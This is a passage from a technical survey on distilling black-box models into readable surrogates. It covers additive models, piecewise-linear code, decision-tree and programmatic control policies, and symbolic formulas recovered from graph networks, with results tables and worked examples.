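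The curves describe the teacher, not just the data it was trained on. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, an expanded version of the paper, using an artificial function that an additive model can represent exactly. An additive model trained directly on the data had an RMSE (the square root of the average squared error) of only 0.02. A network with eight hidden units had an RMSE of 0.46, and so did its additive student. A much larger network had an RMSE of 0.14, and its student had 0.12. The students could have fitted the true function almost perfectly but instead reproduced most of their teachers' errors.

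Another test used a network that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers trained it on measurements that doctors had grouped into ranges, then gave the student the original measurements. The student's curves still had steps at the edges of the doctors' ranges.

The curves can also expose unwanted behavior. For a credit data set from FICO, lenders expect the prediction to move in only one direction as certain features increase. A network's additive student behaved as expected on 15 of 16 such features, but its curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account sloped the wrong way. Tan and colleagues then varied that feature for every applicant and queried the network itself. The network's output moved in the wrong direction for 70 percent of applicants, so the curve matched its behavior for most of them but not all.

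When true outcomes are available, an auditor can train a second additive model on them and compare each of its curves with the student's. Tan and colleagues did this in *Distill-and-Compare*, their audit of COMPAS and other risk scores. They also devised a statistical test for missing inputs, which indicated that the public COMPAS data probably lack at least one important feature that the tool uses.

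### What happens to interactions

An additive student gives each feature the same effect on every input, but many black boxes let a feature's effect depend on other features, which statisticians call an interaction. In a data set on bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour depends on the kind of day. Demand peaks at 7–9 a.m. and 5–7 p.m. on working days, but between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on days off.

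Suppose a teacher predicts the rentals in the second column of the table below, and the transfer set has five working days for every two days off. The last column shows the best additive fit.

| | Teacher | Additive student |
|---|---|---|
| Working day, 8 a.m. | 400 | 343 |
| Working day, 1 p.m. | 200 | 257 |
| Day off, 8 a.m. | 100 | 243 |
| Day off, 1 p.m. | 300 | 157 |

In the student, demand falls by 86 between 8 a.m. and 1 p.m. every day. In the teacher, it falls by 200 on working days and rises by 200 on days off. The student's curve for the hour averages these effects, and because there are more working days, it slopes the wrong way for days off. With equal numbers of both kinds of day, the effects would cancel and the curve would be flat, as if the hour did not matter.

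In general, the curves absorb whatever part of an interaction remains after averaging over the other features, and the rest is lost. Tan and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with an artificial function whose inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. One of its terms is |x₃| raised to the power 2|x₄|. For a fixed x₄, the average of this term over x₃ is 1/(2|x₄| + 1), which falls from 1 at x₄ = 0 to a third at x₄ = ±1. The curve for x₄ includes this average, so it should drop by about 1.53 between 0 and 1, although x₄ by itself lowers the function by only 0.86.

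Another term, x₁·x₂, averages zero for any fixed x₁ because x₂ is positive as often as negative, so it doesn't appear in either curve. Omitting this term alone produces an RMSE of 0.33, close to the student's RMSE of 0.35 against the network. A reader could therefore tell from the student's RMSE, but not from the curves, that something was missing.

An analyst can add terms that depend on two features at once. Tan and colleagues measured how much these terms help on five data sets. The table also uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, expressed here as a percentage. Lower RMSE and higher AUC are better.

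| Data set | Network | Additive student | Additive student with pairs | Tree student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loan risk scores (RMSE) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Magic (AUC) | 94.06 | 90.75 | 90.75 | 91.44 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 | 79.38 |
| FICO credit data (AUC) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 | 78.19 |

On pneumonia and FICO, the plain additive student is as accurate as the network, so any interactions the network learned did not improve its accuracy. Interactions matter a great deal on bicycle rentals, where adding pair terms closes nearly two thirds of the gap between the additive student and the network. The tree student does equally well there, but only when it is very large. A tree six questions deep, with 64 leaves, had an RMSE of 1.0.

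Correlated features cause a different problem. The researchers doubled the number of rentals in the data whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, changed nothing else, and retrained the network. The student's curve for temperature gained a bump in that range, but so did its curve for "feeling temperature", which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. Someone who looked at only one curve would underestimate the change.

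### How well people read the curves

Tan and colleagues also asked 50 people with some training in machine learning to answer questions about surrogates of the bicycle network. One group saw five plotted curves and another saw a decision tree four questions deep. The two surrogates were similarly accurate and used the same five features. Of the people who saw the curves, three quarters noticed the two daily peaks in demand and 45 percent ranked the five features correctly by importance. Nobody who saw the tree did either.

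The curves were less useful for exact answers. Only a third of their readers could work out how the prediction changes when the temperature rises from 15 to 20 degrees at 11 a.m., as could a quarter of the tree's readers. With smaller versions that used two features, everyone managed it with the tree, but only 14 percent did with the curves. These groups each had about a dozen people or fewer, so the percentages are rough. Still, it makes sense that people can see a pattern in a plot more easily than read a precise number from it.

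### From a forest of trees to a few line segments

A curve made of hundreds of small trees is easy to plot but impractical to write down. Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, solve this by distilling such a model a second time. Their teacher is already additive, because each tree in the forest may use only one feature. The student replaces each shape function with a piecewise-linear curve, which a programmer can specify by listing the points, called knots, where its straight segments meet. The curve is flat beyond the first and last knots.

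The Google researchers argue that a plot of the original forest is exact but misleading, because readers tend to ignore small wiggles and different readers may ignore different ones. If a five-segment curve is just as accurate, the reader can safely ignore the wiggles. Code also lets engineers review and edit a model as they would other software.

The method copies each shape function separately. It runs every training input through the function, records the input-output pairs, and finds the curve with the smallest average squared error on those pairs. For a categorical feature, such as the type of criminal charge, it stores one number per category.

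Copying the curves one by one pairs each original function with its own replacement, so an engineer can plot the two together and see which copy went wrong. Training all the curves jointly on the final task might be more accurate, and an engineer who needs that accuracy can use the separate copies as the starting point.

Several of the same researchers had already tried this on additive models made of small neural networks. In *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained such models to rank search results, then replaced each network with a five-segment curve. They scored the rankings by NDCG@5, which measures the choice and order of the top five results and is 100 percent for a perfect ranking. The score barely changed on data from Yahoo, from 71.32 to 71.33 percent, but fell from 43.29 to 41.90 percent on MSLR-WEB30K, a set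 of Microsoft web searches. The curve versions ran 17 to 23 times faster. The curves fit worst where there was little training data.

### How pwlfit places the knots

Finding the best curve is easy once the horizontal positions of the knots are known, because ordinary least squares then gives the best heights. The difficult part is choosing the positions. Ravina and colleagues wrote a program for this, called pwlfit, which works as follows:

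1. If there are more than about a million data points, draw a random sample of that size.
2. Pick 100 candidate positions that divide the data into equal shares, so that there are more candidates where there is more data.
3. Condense the data between each pair of neighboring candidates into two artificial points.
4. Start with the single best knot, then keep adding whichever candidate reduces the error most until there are enough.
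5. Remove each knot in turn and put the best available candidate in its place, which may be the same one. Repeat until nothing changes or the program reaches its limit of ten iterations.

Five segments need six knots, and there are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six positions from 100. An exhaustive search would need a least-squares fit for each of them, for every feature. The greedy search needs 585 fits to place the six knots and 570 for each full round of replacements, so even ten rounds take fewer than 6,300. In theory, it can stop at a set of knots that no single replacement improves, even though a better set exists.

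Condensing makes each fit much cheaper without changing the result. Every curve that the search considers is a straight line between neighboring candidates. For the data points in one such gap, the squared error of any line is

```
error(line) = error(best line) + Σ weight · (line(x) − best line(x))²
```

The formula has no other terms because the errors of a least-squares line average zero and are uncorrelated with *x*. The best line's error is the same for every candidate curve, so it cannot affect which one the search picks. The remaining sum depends on the data only through the best line and the total weight, average position and spread of the points. Two suitably placed points on the best line reproduce all of these.

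For example, the best-fit line for seven points at x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with heights 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 7, is y = x. The program would replace them with the points (1, 1) and (5, 5), each with a weight of 3.5.

| Line | Squared error on seven points | Squared error on two points |
|---|---|---|
| y = x | 4 | 0 |
| y = 3 | 32 | 28 |
| y = 2x | 95 | 91 |

The difference is always 4, so all lines rank the same on both sets of points. With 100 candidates there are 99 gaps, and 198 artificial points replace up to a million real ones.

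The program can also fit a curve against the logarithm of a feature, which it does when this noticeably strengthens the correlation with the output. An analyst can require a curve to only rise or only fall. Google has published the code as a small Python library, *PWLFit*, though not as an officially supported product. Once the forest's inputs and outputs for a feature are in two lists, copying its shape function takes one line:

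```
curve = fitter.fit_pwl(xs, ys, num_segments=5, mono=False)
```

Setting `mono=False` allows the curve to both rise and fall.

### A recidivism model in C++

The listing below is a two-segment version of a model that Ravina and colleagues trained on the public COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The code is rearranged and the names are shorter, but the numbers are the same. The forest from which the model was distilled learned from the true outcomes, so the model is not a copy of the commercial COMPAS tool.

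```
double risk_score(double age, double priors, double stay, int charge) {
  double score = 0;
  score += PWLCurve({{18, 3.13}, {21, 0.5914}, {46, -0.7206}}, "log").Eval(age);
  score += PWLCurve({{0, -0.8415}, {1, -0.4452}, {38, 2.146}}, "log1p").Eval(priors);
  score += PWLCurve({{0, -0.1855}, {3, -0.04099}, {4, 0.2443}}, "log1p").Eval(stay);
  score += EnumCurve({{1, 0.0198}, {2, -0.0384}}).Eval(charge);
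  // one more line for each remaining feature
  return score;
}
```

Each pair of numbers is a knot, with the feature's value first and its contribution to the score second. A reader can see directly from these pairs that being 21 instead of 18 lowers the score by 2.54, almost as much as the 2.99 difference between having 38 prior offenses and having none. Everyone over 46 gets the same contribution for age.

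Values between knots take some arithmetic. For a defendant with three prior offenses, the relevant knots are those at 1 and 38. The label "log1p" means that the curve is straight when plotted against the natural logarithm of 1 + x, so the calculation is

```
position     = (ln 4 − ln 2) / (ln 39 − ln 2)          = 0.233
contribution = −0.4452 + 0.233 · (2.146 + 0.4452)      ≈ 0.159
```

With no prior offenses the contribution is −0.8415, so having three priors rather than none adds about 1.0 to the score. The forest was trained as a standard two-class classifier, so its score should work as a logit. An increase of 1.0 would then multiply the odds of reoffending by about 2.7.

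A reader who overlooks "log1p" and interpolates on the ordinary scale gets −0.305 instead of the correct 0.159, so the sign is wrong. The code is short and complete, but a person needs a calculator and some knowledge of logarithms to compute its output exactly.

### What the rewriting costs

Ravina and colleagues compared the curves with the additive forest they came from, with an unrestricted forest whose trees could combine features, and with curves trained directly on the labels. The tasks were predicting reoffending, predicting FICO's credit risk scores, and ranking on two datasets, MSLR-WEB30K and Chrome Web Store visits. Lower is better in the FICO column, and higher is better in the others.

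| Model | COMPAS (AUC) | FICO (RMSE) | MSLR-WEB30K (NDCG@5) | Chrome Web Store (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted forest | 0.742 | 3.128 | 0.485 | 0.461 |
| Additive forest (teacher) | 0.741 | 3.495 | 0.442 | 0.460 |
| Copied curves, 5 segments | 0.743 | 3.494 | 0.441 | 0.454 |
| Copied curves, 5 segments, each only rising or falling | 0.743 | 3.693 | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Copied curves, 2 segments | 0.742 | 3.617 | 0.438 | 0.452 |
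| Copied curves, 1 segment | 0.741 | 3.781 | 0.432 | 0.449 |
| Directly trained curves, 5 segments | 0.741 | 3.643 | 0.405 | 0.448 |
| Directly trained curves, 20 segments | 0.738 | 3.499 | 0.419 | 0.455 |

On MSLR-WEB30K, going from the unrestricted forest to five-segment curves reduces performance by 0.044. Forbidding interactions accounts for 0.043 of that, and writing the model as code accounts for 0.001. On FICO, the whole loss comes from forbidding interactions. Turning an additive model into code therefore loses almost no performance on these tasks, but replacing an unrestricted black box with that code can lose a lot.

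The COMPAS column is little help in judging any of the methods, because even a single straight segment per feature does as well as the unrestricted forest, and the scores vary by about 0.01 between splits of the data.

These figures measure accuracy, and the paper does not report how often the code and the forest agree overall. That matters little when the code replaces the forest. The experiment also does not test the whole route from a black box to code, because the additive forests learned from true labels rather than a black box's predictions. An analyst could first train an additive student on a black box, as Tan and colleagues did, and then run pwlfit on its curves, but the losses from both steps would reduce fidelity to the black box.

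The directly trained curves were much worse on MSLR-WEB30K, even with 20 segments. This supports training a flexible model first and simplifying it afterwards, although part of the gap may come from better knot placement rather than from having a teacher. The directly trained curves had knots at fixed positions, spaced evenly through the data, because training positions and heights together always gave worse results. For the copied curves, pwlfit placed the knots where they were most useful.

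*Automatic Piecewise Linear Regression (APLR)*, part of the InterpretML library for readable models, selects features, bends and interactions while learning from the labels. According to its documentation, it is often competitive with tree-based methods. Comparing it with pwlfit on the same data would show how much the extra distillation step adds.

### The Chrome Web Store failure

The Chrome Web Store data are the exception. There, rewriting the additive forest as curves lowered the score by 0.0059, more than banning interactions did. To find out why, Ravina and colleagues replaced one shape function at a time, left the other 13 in their original form, and measured how much worse the ranking became.

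Two functions stood out, one of them so erratic that five segments could not fit it. Leaving those two as forests and writing the other twelve as curves shrank the gap to 0.003, so the curves for those two had caused about half of it.

The researchers see this more as a discovery about the teacher, which relied on behavior that no person could interpret, than as a failure of the method. That is reasonable, and separate copying made the discovery easy. But the erratic functions improved rankings on data that the forest had not seen, so at least some of what the curves removed was a real pattern. Outsiders cannot tell what that pattern was, because the published plots hide the values to protect the data.

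An engineer in this position can keep two unreadable functions in an otherwise readable model, accept the lower accuracy, or allow more segments. Requiring every curve to only rise or only fall restricts the model further, and on FICO it raised the error from 3.494 to 3.693. Ravina and colleagues think this can be worth the added error for features where applicants would expect a consistent direction, such as the time since their last late payment. A lender could apply the rule to those features alone and lose less accuracy.

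### Compact additive models since then

Several recent methods build short additive models directly from the labels, without a separate distillation step. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes sparse additive models whose shape functions are step functions, with a penalty for each step. Such a model can be converted into a tree with no more levels than there are features, if splits can have more than two branches. The additive version is usually much shorter. For six features whose shape functions take three values each, the additive model needs 18 numbers, while the equivalent tree could have up to 729 leaves.

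*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) goes further and allows each numeric feature in a classifier at most two thresholds, one for unusually low values and one for unusually high ones. On liver disease data, the program's criteria included bilirubin of at least 5.94 and platelets of at most 137. Of the patients with platelet counts that low, 68.3 percent had the most advanced stage of the disease, compared with 35 percent of all patients.

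The table compares FlagGAM with an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and with XGBoost. The EBM is an additive model built from small trees, much like Ravina and colleagues' teacher, while XGBoost allows interactions. The figures are AUCs averaged over 1,000 random splits.

| Data set | XGBoost | EBM | FlagGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.848 |
| Breast cancer | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
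| Heart disease | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.880 |
| German credit | 0.815 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| Adult income | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| Bank marketing | 0.821 | 0.807 | 0.801 |

On average, forbidding interactions lowers performance by 0.012 here, and reducing the curves to thresholds lowers it by another 0.010. Two thresholds per feature are easier to state than a five-segment curve, but they seem to reduce performance more. However, FlagGAM's accuracy fell less than that of the other methods when values were missing or noisy.

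Many additive models are left as plots. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for studying nucleotide sequences, fits EBMs that consist entirely of ten curves. It shows how many sequences fall under each part of a curve, because the curve is uncertain where data is sparse. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) controls complexity by making each feature's shape function either a straight line or a spline with a limited number of components.

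A short text can also misrepresent the model it describes. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) includes an additive model that predicts with 200 rounds of one-question trees but prints straight-line approximations for the features where a line fits well. Another model in the same collection prints a single slope of 1.54 for a feature, but its predictions come from a hidden EBM that has a threshold in that feature. In Ravina and colleagues' approach, the printed knots are the model that runs, so this mismatch cannot arise.

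### Putting interactions back

Interactions account for most of the loss on MSLR-WEB30K and FICO, so choosing a few good ones could help more than improving the curves. FAST, the usual program for choosing them, considers only pairs of features. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead choose interactions using a black-box teacher, TabPFN. This large network is pretrained on artificial tables and can make predictions for a new data set without further training.

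For each example, the method hides different combinations of features, measures how TabPFN's output changes, and identifies which groups of two or three features act together. It then adds the groups that appear most often across examples to an EBM, which is trained on the true labels rather than TabPFN's predictions.

They tested this on 79 small data sets, ranking nine ways of choosing interactions according to how accurate the resulting models were. The new method had an average rank of 3.5 on regression and 3.1 on classification, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. It more often produced the more accurate model, but ranks don't measure the size of the difference in accuracy.

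The added terms are harder to write as code. A pair of features needs a surface instead of a curve, a group of three cannot be shown in a single plot, and pwlfit handles only functions of one input. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) limits interactions to pairs and reports that its smooth splines remain readable without a separate feature-selection step.

A more restricted kind of interaction fits into short code. Zhuang and colleagues multiply each feature's curve by a weight that depends on the context, such as the user's region, so that a feature can matter more in some regions than in others. The model is still a sum of curves, and a reader can look up each curve's weight for any given user. On Chrome Web Store data, adding these weights raised NDCG@5 from 34.94 to 39.88 percent, and replacing the network behind each curve with five segments lowered it only to 39.42. Some of the gain must come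 from the context information itself, which the simpler model did not have.

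## Control policies copied into programs

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation, or state. Playing a video game or steering a car takes a long series of actions, each of which affects the next state. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy by trial and error, trying to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, such as one game or one lap. The policy is often a neural network, which researchers copy into trees and programs so that people can read it or prove how it will behave. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works on readable policies, 34 of which use surrogates. Decision trees are the most common form.

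### How small errors compound

A control policy's actions affect its later inputs, whereas a loan model's decision on one applicant doesn't affect who applies next. Suppose a network always drives along the middle of the road, and a student learns from recordings of its steering. The recordings contain no examples of recovering from the edge, because the network never went there, so if a small mistake takes the student to the edge, it hasn't been trained on what to do next.

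Suppose the student makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps. The table compares a student that recovers at once with one that never recovers and so loses every step from its first mistake onward.

| Episode length | Average steps lost, immediate recovery | Average steps lost, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 |

Doubling the episode length doubles the loss if the student can recover from mistakes and triples it if the student cannot. While mistakes are still rare, the loss without recovery grows roughly with the square of the length. A student with 99 percent fidelity on the teacher's states can therefore still fail for more than a third of a 100-step episode.

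The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The student acts, the teacher labels the states the student reaches, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as behavioral cloning (imitating a fixed set of recordings) with an interactive loop added. The loop needs a teacher that can label states on demand and a place, usually a simulator, where the student can safely make mistakes.

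### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Craven had already used TREPAN on a reinforcement-learning network in 1996. The network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building, deciding whether a car should stop or continue. The extracted tree had only four internal nodes and agreed with the network on 89 to 92 percent of states, depending on the traffic. They mostly disagreed where the network gave both actions nearly the same value, so the choice hardly mattered. But Craven measured agreement only on states that the network had reached, so we don't know how well the tree would have run the elevators.

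VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, combines DAgger with the idea that some mistakes matter more than others. It uses the teacher's Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the teacher afterwards. Each state gets a weight:

```
weight(s) = Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, worst action)
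```

In the video game Pong, the three possible actions might have values of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 while the ball is moving away, for a weight of 0.2. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 10, 8 and 5, for a weight of 5. VIPER then works as follows:

1. Let the teacher play several games, and record every state along with the teacher's action.
2. Draw a training set from the recorded states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight. The second Pong state is 25 times as likely to be drawn as the first.
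3. Fit a decision tree to this set.
4. Let the tree play, and add the states it reaches to the record, labeled with the teacher's actions.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the best of all the trees.

An artificial example in the paper shows why counting disagreements is not enough. A corridor has a reward of 30 behind a door near the left end and a reward of 29.5 at the right end. The teacher walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left disagrees with the teacher only at the door, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A student that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5. The first student has higher fidelity, but the second does better when the reward lost through each wrong action is added up. VIPER's weight is a cruder version of that sum because it is based on the worst action rather than the one the student would take.

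Bastani and colleagues prove that, with a cost-weighted loss, the lost reward grows at most in proportion to the episode's length if the student is accurate in the critical states. The earlier guarantee for DAgger allows it to grow with the square of the length. Bastani and colleagues' proof doesn't cover decision trees, which violate one of its assumptions, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental.

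| Task | Teacher's reward | Tree's reward | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The first three trees earn the maximum reward. On Atari Pong, DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. The Pong tree uses measurements such as the ball's position and speed, not pixels.

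*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large VIPER trees are not simulatable, even though a person can look up the rules behind any single action. That description fits the half-cheetah tree and probably the Atari Pong tree.

### Proofs about the copy

VIPER's main purpose, however, was to produce policies that a computer can check. In toy Pong, a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play while it bounces off the other three sides. Each step of the game falls into one of finitely many linear cases, because the tree outputs one fixed action in each leaf and the ball moves in straight lines. Bastani and colleagues wrote these cases as a logical formula. They used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, to search for a game in which a ball starting in the upper half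 of the screen does not return there within 40 steps.

The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found a game it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Z3 then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

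The proof applies to the tree, not the network. The original network did not lose the game that Z3 found, but nobody knows whether it would lose others. An engineer has to replace the network with the tree to benefit from the proof.

The researchers had no equations for Atari Pong, so they checked a weaker property, namely how far a state can shift before the policy's action changes. Checking the tree took less than three seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same task, a specialized verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

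A policy can earn a perfect reward and still lack a property engineers want, such as stability, which requires the system to settle at its target. The cart-pole tree kept the pole from falling, but neither the tree nor its teacher was stable in this sense. To get a stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to copy a different teacher, a controller from classical control theory.

### Programs that drive a car

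In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) copy a policy into a small programming language. Programs in it can read a sensor's current or past values, add up recent readings, do arithmetic and choose between cases with if-then-else. The researchers also write a grammar, called a sketch, that narrows the search further. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows only PID controllers and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that computes a control action from the current gap from a target, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in the gap.

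The search starts with a neural network trained to drive. The algorithm generates programs that fit the sketch, tunes their constants to match the network's actions, and races the closest matches to choose a starting program. It then repeatedly drives a lap with the current program, records the action the network would have taken at each moment, and looks for a similar program that matches those actions better. It stops when the reward no longer improves. Searching for high rewards directly is harder because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically.

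This is the acceleration program for a track called Aalborg, rewritten in Python:

```
target = 0.44 if abs(track_pos[-1]) < 0.001 else 0.40
accelerate = (3.97 * (target - rpm[-1])
              + 0.01 * sum(target - r for r in rpm[-5:])
              + 48.79 * (rpm[-2] - rpm[-1]))
```

The program uses two of the 29 available sensors: engine speed and distance from the center line. A reader can see that the car aims for a higher engine speed only when it is almost exactly in the middle of the track. The table shows how much each part of the method affects the lap time. "None" means the search found no program able to finish within twelve hours.

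| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| Program, full method | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| Program without if-then-else | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Program found without a teacher | 2:07 | none |
| Program trained only on the network's own laps | none | none |
| Program found without the sketch | none | none |

The fifth row shows the effect of compounding errors. Without labels for the states that the program itself reached, the search never produced a program that could complete a lap. Even with the full method, the program's laps were 13 percent slower than the network's on the easier track and 45 percent slower on Aalborg.

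Verma and colleagues also proved some properties of the program. For example, if engine speed barely changes over six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They did not prove that the car stays on the track, which would require a model of the car and the road as well as the program.

### Driving on new tracks

The programs finished all four tracks that neither they nor the networks had trained on, while the networks crashed on every one. Verma and colleagues suggest that a good sketch prevents overfitting.

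Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly. They trained new networks with half the reward for speed. The last two columns cover only the networks that had learned to complete their training track.

| New track | Original networks | Program's lap | Cautious networks that finished | Their average lap |
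|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | crashed | 1:40 | 10 of 13 | 1:48 |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:51 | 9 of 13 | 1:54 |
| Alpine-2 | crashed | 3:16 | 4 of 4 | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:19 | 4 of 4 | 2:46 |

So a policy can handle new tracks without being a program, and caution probably explains much of the original gap. But the cautious networks were unreliable to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish the easier training track, and only 4 of 15 learned to finish Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that the programs would have failed on the new tracks if the search had optimized them better for the old ones, which would mean that the programs benefited from being imperfect copies.

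In a separate test, the programs also coped better than the network with missing sensor readings. When Verma and colleagues blocked the program's two sensors half the time, the program drove 1,477 meters on Aalborg before crashing, while the network drove 71.

A network may also learn behavior that the programming language cannot express. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by keeping the network, during training, close to what a program can imitate. This is similar to the tree penalty of Wu and colleagues.

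### Comparing the readability of different forms

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made the broadest comparison of surrogate forms. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 smaller policies for 16 tasks, including classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. These policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees (whose nodes test weighted sums of features) and small neural networks.

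The researchers translated every policy into plain Python without loops or array operations, so that all the arithmetic was visible. This is a linear policy for driving an underpowered car up a hill, where `s[0]` is the car's position and `s[1]` its velocity:

```
left  =  0.969*s[0] - 30.830*s[1] + 0.575
coast = -0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1] - 0.630
right = -0.763*s[0] +  8.237*s[1] + 0.054
# choose the action with the largest value
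```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.05, the values are about −1.45, 0.60 and 0.85, so the car accelerates to the right.

Kohler and colleagues used a program's running time to approximate the effort of working out one action, and its size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were more readable than neural networks when measured by running time. But size counts every branch of a tree, and by that measure a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had argued.

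No form was best on every task. A small neural network gave the best compromise between reward and readability for landing a spacecraft, while a tree did so for Pong. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong and half-cheetah, whose states consist of 20 and 17 numbers, but none solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose states consist of 180. DAgger produced better policies than behavioral cloning on both the control problems and the robots, which confirmed the value of training on states the student visits.

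The two measures agree with some earlier findings from user studies, but nobody read the 40,000 policies. Multiplying two decimals is almost as easy as comparing them for a processor but not for a person, so running time probably understates how much harder formulas are to follow than trees.

### Shrinking a policy one edit at a time

A large decision tree may contain a smaller one that works nearly as well. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distill networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. Their program runs the policy, counts the visits to each node, and tries removing the least-visited nodes. Because a rarely visited node may still be crucial, the program tests the pruned policy and accepts the cut only if the reward stays above a set limit. A log of the accepted cuts shows reviewers how each one affected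 the reward.

The cart-pole tree shrank to six leaves without losing performance. On a version of the spacecraft task, the average reward fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126 leaves, then rose to 206 with 32. Rewards varied so much between episodes that part of this recovery may be due to chance.

Pruning cannot restore reward lost when the policy is first copied into a tree. On half-cheetah, the 1,024-leaf tree earned 56 percent of its teacher's reward before any pruning, whereas VIPER's much larger tree earned 96 percent of a weaker teacher's reward. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by counting leaves and say that user studies are still needed to check whether leaf count matches what people understand.

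Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, designed a study in which people read a distilled policy and predict its next action in an Atari game. Their trees generally performed better than linear or logistic regression. However, the trees use 16 features that a neural network learns from the screen, rather than named quantities such as the position of a ball. A person can therefore follow a tree's conditions but still not know what the features mean.

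In their experiments, one of the networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in every recorded state, so a one-line program would match it perfectly on those states.

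## Formulas and algorithms recovered from inside a network

An engineer who can see inside a model can fit the surrogate to the model's internal values as well as its outputs. This helps most when the network splits the problem into parts, because the engineer can then copy each part separately.

### Formulas for the parts of a graph network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used this approach to rediscover laws of physics with graph networks, which treat a physical system as a set of interacting particles. For each pair of particles, one small neural network computes a message, which is a list of numbers. The graph network adds up the messages for each particle, and a second small network turns the total into a prediction, such as the particle's acceleration. This layout mirrors Newtonian mechanics,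 where the sum of the forces on a particle determines its acceleration.

After training, they ran symbolic regression on each of the two small networks separately. If each network has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search would cover 10¹⁸ pairs, while two separate searches would cover two billion formulas.

The messages were hard to interpret at first because the network spread the information across all 100 numbers in each message, although a force in two dimensions needs only two. Cranmer and colleagues tried a penalty that pushes most of the numbers toward zero, and also tried limiting each message to two numbers. The table shows how well the true forces account for the strongest message components, where 1 is a perfect match.

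| Force, in two dimensions | 100 numbers | 100 numbers with penalty | Two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Attraction falling with distance squared | 0.004 | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 |

The paper credits the penalty with the highest correlations, but for electric charges the penalty failed completely and only the strict limit worked.

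For springs, symbolic regression on the strongest component gave

```
1.36·Δy + 0.60·Δx − (0.60·Δx + 1.37·Δy)/r − 0.0025
```

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical gaps between two particles, and *r* is the distance. The coefficients nearly match, so the formula is close to (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/*r*). It is zero at *r* = 1, the spring's natural length, and changes sign there, as a spring's force should. The formula mixes Δx and Δy because nothing in training makes the network align its numbers with the horizontal and vertical axes.

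Cranmer and colleagues then took a problem for which nobody knew the formula. They used a simulation with 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter, and predicted how far the density around each halo exceeds the average. The result was

```
excess density of halo i = C1 + e_i / (C2 + C3·M_i)
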